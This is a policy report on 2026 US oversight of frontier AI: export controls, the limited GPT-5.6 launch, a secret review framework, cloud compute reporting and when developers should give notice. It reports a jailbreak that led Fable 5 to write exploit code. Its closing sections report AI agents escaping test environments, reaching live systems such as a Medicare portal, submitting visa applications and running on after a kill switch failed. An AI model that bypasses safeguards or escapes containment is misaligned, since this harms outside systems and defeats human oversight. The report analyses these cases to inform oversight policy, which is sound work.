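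On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

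Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave an account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

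Anthropic obviously wanted the flaw to look minor, but its comparison can be checked because it names the models and the tasks. The government's letter contained no reasoning to weigh against it. If the comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers, who could have used other models.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

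Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began. He told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Bove called the result a fragile truce (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own post lists four:

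- Designated officials get early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and test both before broad release.
- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It works with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

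The promise of early access goes further than the order because it covers national security in general, not only hacking, and has no 30-day limit. Anthropic says these commitments partly continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the export controls don't explain all of them.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told officials which partners were taking part. It also says that OpenAI had shown them its plans and the models' capabilities before the release, and that they had asked it to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

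OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In testing, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still chose a phased release, partly because it thought such tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

The company complied but objected to the arrangement, arguing that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others and should not become the long-term default. It described cooperating as the strongest path to a wider release while the government worked out a repeatable process. The government gave the go-ahead for a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a Center for American Progress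 article. The wider release followed that month.

Anthropic had a history of conflict with the administration, including the dispute over military use of its models, so the government might have singled it out. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as showing that the government had not.

### The unpublished framework

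The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. That evening, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies had earlier marked up a draft but could not scan or photograph the final text at the meeting, and that some were working largely from memory.

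Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either quality. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

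| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA director decides which models are covered | Documented | The order |
| Companies may decline to take part | Documented | The order |
| The framework excludes open models | Reported | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| It has no process for reporting incidents to the public | Reported | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| It formalises what happened with GPT-5.6 | Inferred | The launch came first, and OpenAI hoped for a repeatable process |
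| A company that refuses review risks export controls | Inferred | The action against Anthropic |
| The passing score, the trusted partners and how long reviews take in practice | Unknown | No public document gives them |

If the report about open models is right, Halden could avoid the review by publishing its weights. That would be odd, because a developer can't recall published weights. Sources also told Axios that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. That omission is realistic, because such a restriction would be hard to enforce, but it doesn't explain why officials would not want to see these models beforehand.

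The framework is also a poor tool for dealing with Chinese developers. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Tarn, the invented start-up with a distilled model that is good at hacking, might also escape review, because officials might not consider its model state of the art even if it passed the classified test.

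Because of the secrecy, companies that were not at the meeting may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the dangerous test material classified but publishing a simple screen, based on compute or capability, that would show developers whether to expect a review. Publishing the screen would give attackers little help and would let companies plan for a review before training.

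The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's voluntary testing scheme.

### Is this licensing in practice?

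The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market, then asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and then approved the broad release. The Center argues that after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions in Lawfare, so the two are not independent assessments.

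The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the political right. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and wrote on 26 June that the prediction had proved correct. The article mainly complains that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval. It argues that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release.

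One group worries that developers who don't know the requirements may delay useful products or spend money on the wrong safeguards. The Center for American Progress is more concerned about political abuse. It gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly naming the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic Party's. It doesn't show that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without published criteria.

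The administration describes the arrangement as cooperation. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" (IAPP, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). In September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Section 3(c) supports this account, since a developer can stay out of the review without breaking the order.

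There is also a case for giving the government some power to intervene. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that the directive had met none of these standards.

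Whether the critics are right depends partly on what counts as a licence. No known rule forbids a release until the government approves it. The controls on Fable 5 did require a licence, but for access by foreigners, and they came after release. OpenAI received a request, and no public document shows that the government backed it with a legal order.

In practice, a request can work like an order if the company expects to lose more by refusing. Let d be the daily cost of a delayed launch, w the daily cost of a forced withdrawal and p the chance that refusing leads to one. Using the 12 days that OpenAI waited and the 18 days that Anthropic's controls lasted, complying is cheaper when:

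12 × d < p × 18 × w

If a day of withdrawal costs the same as a day of delay, a company should comply only if it thinks the probability that refusal would lead to a withdrawal is at least two-thirds. But pulling a product that customers already rely on is probably worse than launching late. If a day of withdrawal costs three times as much as a day of delay, the company should comply whenever that probability is above about 22%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why one use of export controls could change how other companies respond to requests.

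The critics are therefore right about June and early July, when the government effectively decided whether two companies could offer their best models widely. Their evidence is weaker for the period after August. The administration could reply that it was improvising in June because the framework did not yet exist, and that the framework has since provided an agreed procedure. It can't show this while the framework's text is secret. If a major developer released a covered model without a review and the government did nothing, that would be good evidence that participation is voluntary.

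Several bills in Congress would replace the arrangement with rules set by law.

### The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the signers listed in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

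The accord's four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models hacking into other systems. An outside party evaluates these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board reviews progress reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but neither he nor the companies announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

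The accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and it is better suited to dealing with such incidents than to giving the government advance notice. As Duball describes it, none of its four points requires a company to tell the government about a planned training run or to submit a model before release. An auditor might find out about an unreleased model while checking a company's controls, but would not necessarily tell the government.

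Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. The White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce its controls. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that these plans must include a timetable and cover cyber and biological security. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

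These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the audit will be harder. The companies stressed at the meeting that they still needed standards for auditing internal controls, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what counts as a good result. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body.

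### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump followed the accord with a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now uses for AI. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

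*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Its report to the president is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

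Two parts of the force's work could lead to compulsory notification of incidents, though not of new models. Under its reported charter, the force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the force's vice chairs, is also to build a system for companies to give early warning of such events.

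The force's leaders have put pressure on companies without waiting for a law. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and they warned the industry that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They did not publish a deadline for reporting an incident or a penalty for missing it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat whose bill would set federal rules for frontier developers, objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

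## What can cloud providers see, and what must they report?

A cloud provider knows who is paying for its chips, how many the customer has and for how long. From these records it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done, and it can often make a good guess at whether a very large job is training a model. It normally can't see the customer's code or data, or what the customer is doing on another provider's chips.

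In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order behind it a year later. In November 2026 the department adopted an export control on cloud computing. Suppliers now need a licence to provide more than a modest amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, but nobody has to report a training run.

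### What a provider can observe

Providers keep detailed records so that they can bill customers, maintain their machines and catch fraud. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies, other public documents and conversations with providers to examine which of these records would help a regulator.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
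|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| What the customer rented | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Activity across the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job would probably run slower |
| Activity inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, but the job would probably run slower |
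| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No | It is already hidden |

Billing records are the most useful for checking a compute threshold because a customer can hardly alter them. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, for 30 days:

5,000 × 10^15 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Even if the chips ran constantly at full speed, the customer could not have reached 10^26 FLOP, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the total but still leave it below that figure. The provider can therefore rule out a run above the American threshold from the invoice alone. To rule out one above the European threshold of 10^25, it also needs to know how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. It can estimate this from counters inside the chips, memory traffic or power draw, though power draw gives the roughest estimate because it doesn't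 rise in proportion to the work done. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold.

Few customers would need a closer look. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,000 H100s.

An invoice doesn't show whether the customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between machines in regular patterns and exchange little with the outside internet. Six providers told the researchers in interviews that they often already collected such information to improve their services.

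Researchers have had some success classifying jobs from these signals. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT and told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. That accuracy alone would not be enough for a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are reportable training runs, and its classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. Accuracy might also be lower with real customers, since the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware.

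Heim and colleagues therefore propose asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing each declaration with the classifier's result, and having staff investigate doubtful cases.

### What a provider cannot reliably tell

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large pre-training runs and large-scale use of finished models. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise, because a model spends much of that training producing answers and may look from the outside like one serving customers. The problem grows as developers shift compute to post-training.

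A provider also can't tell which model a customer is running, what data went into it or whether the customer tested it for safety. It could not have applied Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, for instance, because it would not have known that the training data were biological.

Confidential computing, which runs a job inside a protected area of the chip, might eventually let a customer prove one fact about the job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the rest. Some chips, including the H100, have such an area, but as of early 2024 nobody had fully tested this kind of proof in commercial data centres.

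A cloud provider's records may not show who is really renting the chips, because a shell company can rent them for a hidden owner. Banks face the same problem and investigate risky clients more thoroughly, sometimes by commissioning an intelligence report on who controls them. Cloud providers could afford to do this for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but not for everyone who rents a single machine.

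### The roles that researchers propose

The idea of using cloud providers as a checkpoint comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their clients. When Egan and Heim (2023) published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the government set a threshold in total operations and review it regularly. Above that threshold, providers would check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a government description of high-risk customers.

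Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, which some members of Congress wanted. Once a chip has left the country, the government can't recall it or control its use, but a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer is using and cut off access at any time. They also feared that a ban would cost American companies business while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

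The 2024 paper, on which Egan and Heim both worked, gives providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect model weights and other secrets from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether its claims about a job match what the machines did.
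- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

By acting as verifiers and enforcers, cloud providers could make a notification rule much harder to ignore. Suppose Halden rents its chips from a cloud provider, and the law requires Halden to notify an agency before training with more than 10^26 FLOP. The provider could ask for proof of the notice before turning on the cluster. If Halden replied that it was training several small models instead of one large one, the provider could check whether the machines were working on separate jobs.

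Heim and colleagues would often leave records with the cloud provider until officials made a lawful request, and would require automatic reports only in defined cases, such as a very large training run. On security, they thought good providers and careful customers could stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

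The cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110 covered only foreign customers. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad, rather than the Defense Production Act.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately owned it, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. It would also have required them to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Reports would have been due within 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider had reason to know of it. The government could have ordered a provider to restrict an account, but only where foreign customers had shown a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It could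 not have stopped a training run on the grounds that the finished model might be dangerous.

The identity checks were the most disputed part because they applied to all foreign customers, however little computing they rented. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications objected that the checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues avoided most of this dispute by limiting their scheme to customers at the frontier of AI.

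The proposal would not have helped officials check on American developers. If Halden rented chips from an American provider and failed to report a run, the provider would have had no duty to report the run itself. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers so that the government could compare a developer's notice with its provider's records.

Rescinding the order removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but the identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order on cyberattacks.

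### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

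On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one has been in force since 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides each application on its merits.

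Total processing performance (TPP) measures the speed of a chip, adjusted for the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. According to an analysis in The National Law Review (2026), it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to exceed an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

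This is very little computing power by frontier standards. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s run at:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

| Training compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (the 2023 order's threshold for biological models) | About 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | About 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (threshold in California and New York) | Over 10 years |

Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve the length of each run. A company that stayed just below the licence threshold could not realistically train a model that would need reporting in California, but it could train a large biology model in a few days.

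TPP also measures computing speed, not how long the chips are used. A company that rented 20,000 H100s for four hours would be far above the threshold, although it would do only about 10^23 FLOP of work. The threshold may apply to several customers combined. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre. If so, ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

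### Linked sites and customer checks

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as a single resource. A digital connection is enough to link sites in different places, so a data centre operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings.

The rule also covers intermediaries. For example, a supplier may need a licence if a data centre's customer is a Singaporean company that is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore advises data centres to ask customers how they will use the chips, including whether they will train models.

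Before shipping chips to a data centre, a supplier should get information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a strong reason to run KYC checks, since they may be unable to buy chips without them.

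The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that starts serving covered companies above the threshold needs a licence even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show people, is exempt if the supplier files details with BIS, including the customer and the amount of computing power. Katten points out that another passage in the rule seems to require a licence for such systems after 90 days, so companies can't yet be sure of the exemption.

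The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to another article in The National Law Review (2026), the report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, and the destination, product, quantity, TPP and date. It is due by the first business day of the following month. BIS will therefore know how many chips an American company has received in Malaysia, for example, but not what the company is training on them.

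### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them could get. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

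The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added an export control on the unpublished weights of some advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that wanted to store such weights in a foreign data centre might have had to apply for a licence, and officials would have learned from the application that the model existed. The framework's repeal removed this possible source of information.

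BIS kept some of the rule's other provisions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that US controls still apply to advanced chips anywhere in the world when a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own products.

The remote-access rule's threshold is less than half that of the older AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence. But the older threshold applied to chips that a company bought, while the new one applies to the computing power that covered companies can use.

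### The dispute over BIS's authority

US export law lets BIS control goods, software and technology that leave the country. It is less clear whether BIS can also control a service that a foreign company provides with those goods. BIS weakened the case for this when it told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

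BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS argues that a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" in China already covered cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, some companies have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS invites them to report themselves. Many will feel misled, since the 2023 text did not mention rented computing.

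BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating new chip sales than existing data centres. Export controls ordinarily include requiring a licence because of how the buyer will use the goods, but requiring one from a foreign operator that already owns its chips and is only taking on a new customer comes much closer to regulating a service. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences for existing services would lift.

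The government also produced the rule in an unusual way. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. A court might give less weight to BIS's expertise if BIS did not write the rule, but the unusual process doesn't make the rule unlawful.

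### Why an export control is not notice of a training run

Unlike a notification rule, the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is rather than what the customer is building. If Halden, an American company, rented 100,000 H100s in Norway and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the data centre would not need a licence under the remote-access rule, and BIS would receive no notice of the run. If a Chinese carmaker rented 800 H100s in the same building to simulate crashes, the supplier or the data centre would need a licence, even though the carmaker was not training a model.

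The two kinds of rule also produce different information. From a licence application, BIS would learn who wants the computing power and where the chips are. The applicant might mention training, but the threshold doesn't depend on it, and the applicant would not have to say when a run starts, how much compute it will use in total or what the developer has found in tests. If BIS refuses the licence, the Chinese company may train the same model on other chips, so the government will have made the run harder but may know less about it.

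The remote-access rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Texas data centre, because its text applies only to chips in foreign countries. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to report that company if it trained a large enough model. Neither rule would have required a report on an American company that rented chips in the United States.

The customer checks could still help a future notification rule. Data centres around the world now collect information about who owns their customers and, if they follow Katten's advice, about whether those customers train models. Congress could require them to pass on a small part of this information when a customer's use approaches 10^26 FLOP.

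### Privacy

Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider have reason to worry about what it records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even data about how busy a machine is could reveal something about the customer's work. Some large providers also build AI models, so a developer may be renting from a competitor.

A narrow reporting rule would address most of the privacy objection. Cloud providers already collect billing and network data for their own purposes, and a report could contain only the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated total compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the customers are companies spending tens of millions of dollars, and privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. The objection is much stronger against a rule like the 2024 US proposal, which would have required identity checks on every foreign customer.

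### Customers that move abroad

A developer that wants to avoid reporting could rent chips from a provider in a country with no such rule. When Egan and Heim wrote, most cloud providers were American, which gave the United States some influence. But Egan and Heim expected the scheme to need similar rules in other countries in the long run.

The remote-access rule suggests a way to reach foreign providers without waiting for an international agreement. The United States can attach conditions to advanced chips wherever they go, because few data centres can do without them. In 2026 BIS already required buyers in certain chip sales to China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, as a condition of the licence, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). BIS could in principle also require foreign data centres to report very large training runs as a condition of buying chips.

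This method causes political friction and may become less effective over time. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and promised "necessary measures" in response. Each new condition gives foreign buyers another reason to look for chips made elsewhere.

### Jobs split between providers

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages, each using 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a different provider, and moves the weights between stages. Each provider sees only a third of the total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Criminals do something similar when they split a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic bank report.

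Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should record how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. If each stage lasts 30 days, the customer is using about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that rate, the customer would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 75 days, within the normal length of a large run. A rule could require a report on any customer using compute that fast. The rule would also cover customers who only needed a lot of chips for a month, so the provider would have to ask what they were doing.

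A developer that used all three providers at once would leave a different trace, because the sites would have to exchange data during the run and providers measure traffic in and out of their clusters. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a large run needed its chips in one place. Better methods for training across several sites would weaken this safeguard.

A single provider can't add up the total in either case. Somebody has to combine the records, so Heim and colleagues want all providers to report in a standard form. If providers shared records with each other instead, they might break competition law, and Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what they could share. The remote-access rule has the same weakness. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five providers and combined them for one job, the sites would probably count as linked, but each provider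 would have to find out about the other four.

### Developers that own their data centres

The hardest case is a developer, such as Google or Meta, that runs its own data centres instead of renting from a cloud provider. Egan and Heim suggested that a KYC scheme might cover in-house computing, and Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape the rules by calling its work internal. Their schemes could make such a company keep the same records as a cloud provider, and officials would have known where to look from the 2023 duty to report large clusters. But the records would come from the developer itself rather than from an independent business with its own legal duties.

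Cloud reporting would therefore be most useful for developers like Birchwell, the invented new entrant. Such a company is likely to rent its chips, and officials may never have heard of it. Cloud reporting would be least useful for checking what the largest developers say they train in their own data centers.

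## How early should notice come, and should a government be able to act on it?

A developer could notify a government before training starts, partway through, before its own staff use the finished model, or before anyone outside the company gets it. The strongest case is for a short notice before training and a fuller one before the model can first act on real computer systems, which is usually months before release. None of the main US proposals clearly requires either notice. Several would let the government halt a model. This power need not amount to licensing if officials have to justify each order, the order expires, and a court can review it quickly.

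### Four possible dates

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP from 1 March to 30 June, lets its engineers use it from 1 July, and releases it on 15 September.

| Date of notice | What Halden knows | What it can still change | Cost of a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts on 1 March | Its chips, planned compute and security | Almost everything, including whether to train | Nothing if it files early; otherwise about $50 million in idle chips |
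| On passing 10^26 FLOP, about 10 April | Rough scores from saved copies | The rest of training, post-training, security | About $50 million in idle chips |
| Before internal deployment on 1 July | Early test results | Who uses the model and what it can reach | Slower research |
| Before external deployment on 15 September | Full test results | Safeguards, first customers, release date | A month of sales, and a month in which defenders lack the model |

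The figure for idle chips uses Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which makes this run cost about $210 million over 122 days:

30 × ($210 million ÷ 122) ≈ $52 million

Halden can avoid that cost by filing on 30 January, while it is still preparing data, but not by filing on 10 April, when a pause would stop a run already under way. Officials would also gain little from a pause in April, since most of the post-training that shapes the model's abilities has yet to happen. A compute milestone therefore suits a notice that doesn't require Halden to stop work, and an agency could use the notice to check Halden's January forecast.

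Delay before release has a cost that doesn't appear in Halden's accounts. If the compute needed to match a model falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, then after a wait of t days it has fallen by:

1 − 10^(−t/365)

That is about 17% after 30 days and 43% after 90, which matters most if the government is trying to keep an ability scarce.

### Why notice of release misses internal use

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September 2026 over safety concerns. A rule that required notice only when a model is released would not have covered this one, even if OpenAI's staff kept using it.

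Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face in July showed. Fladgate reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments and in some cases reached live systems. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the country's prime minister disclosed it on 23 September. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

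Many of these agents escaped during tests, before what a company would ordinarily call internal deployment. A notice due on 1 July, when Halden's engineers start using the model, could therefore come too late. A better trigger would be the first time the model has tools that could reach a real system if the isolation failed, including during a test. Halden might give a partly trained copy such tools in May. It would need to notify only once for each model, since one model may go through thousands of tests.

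Notice would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents. But with notice, officials would have known that the tests were under way and whom to call when something went wrong. For the Medicare breach, a short deadline for reporting incidents would have helped more than any notice about the model.

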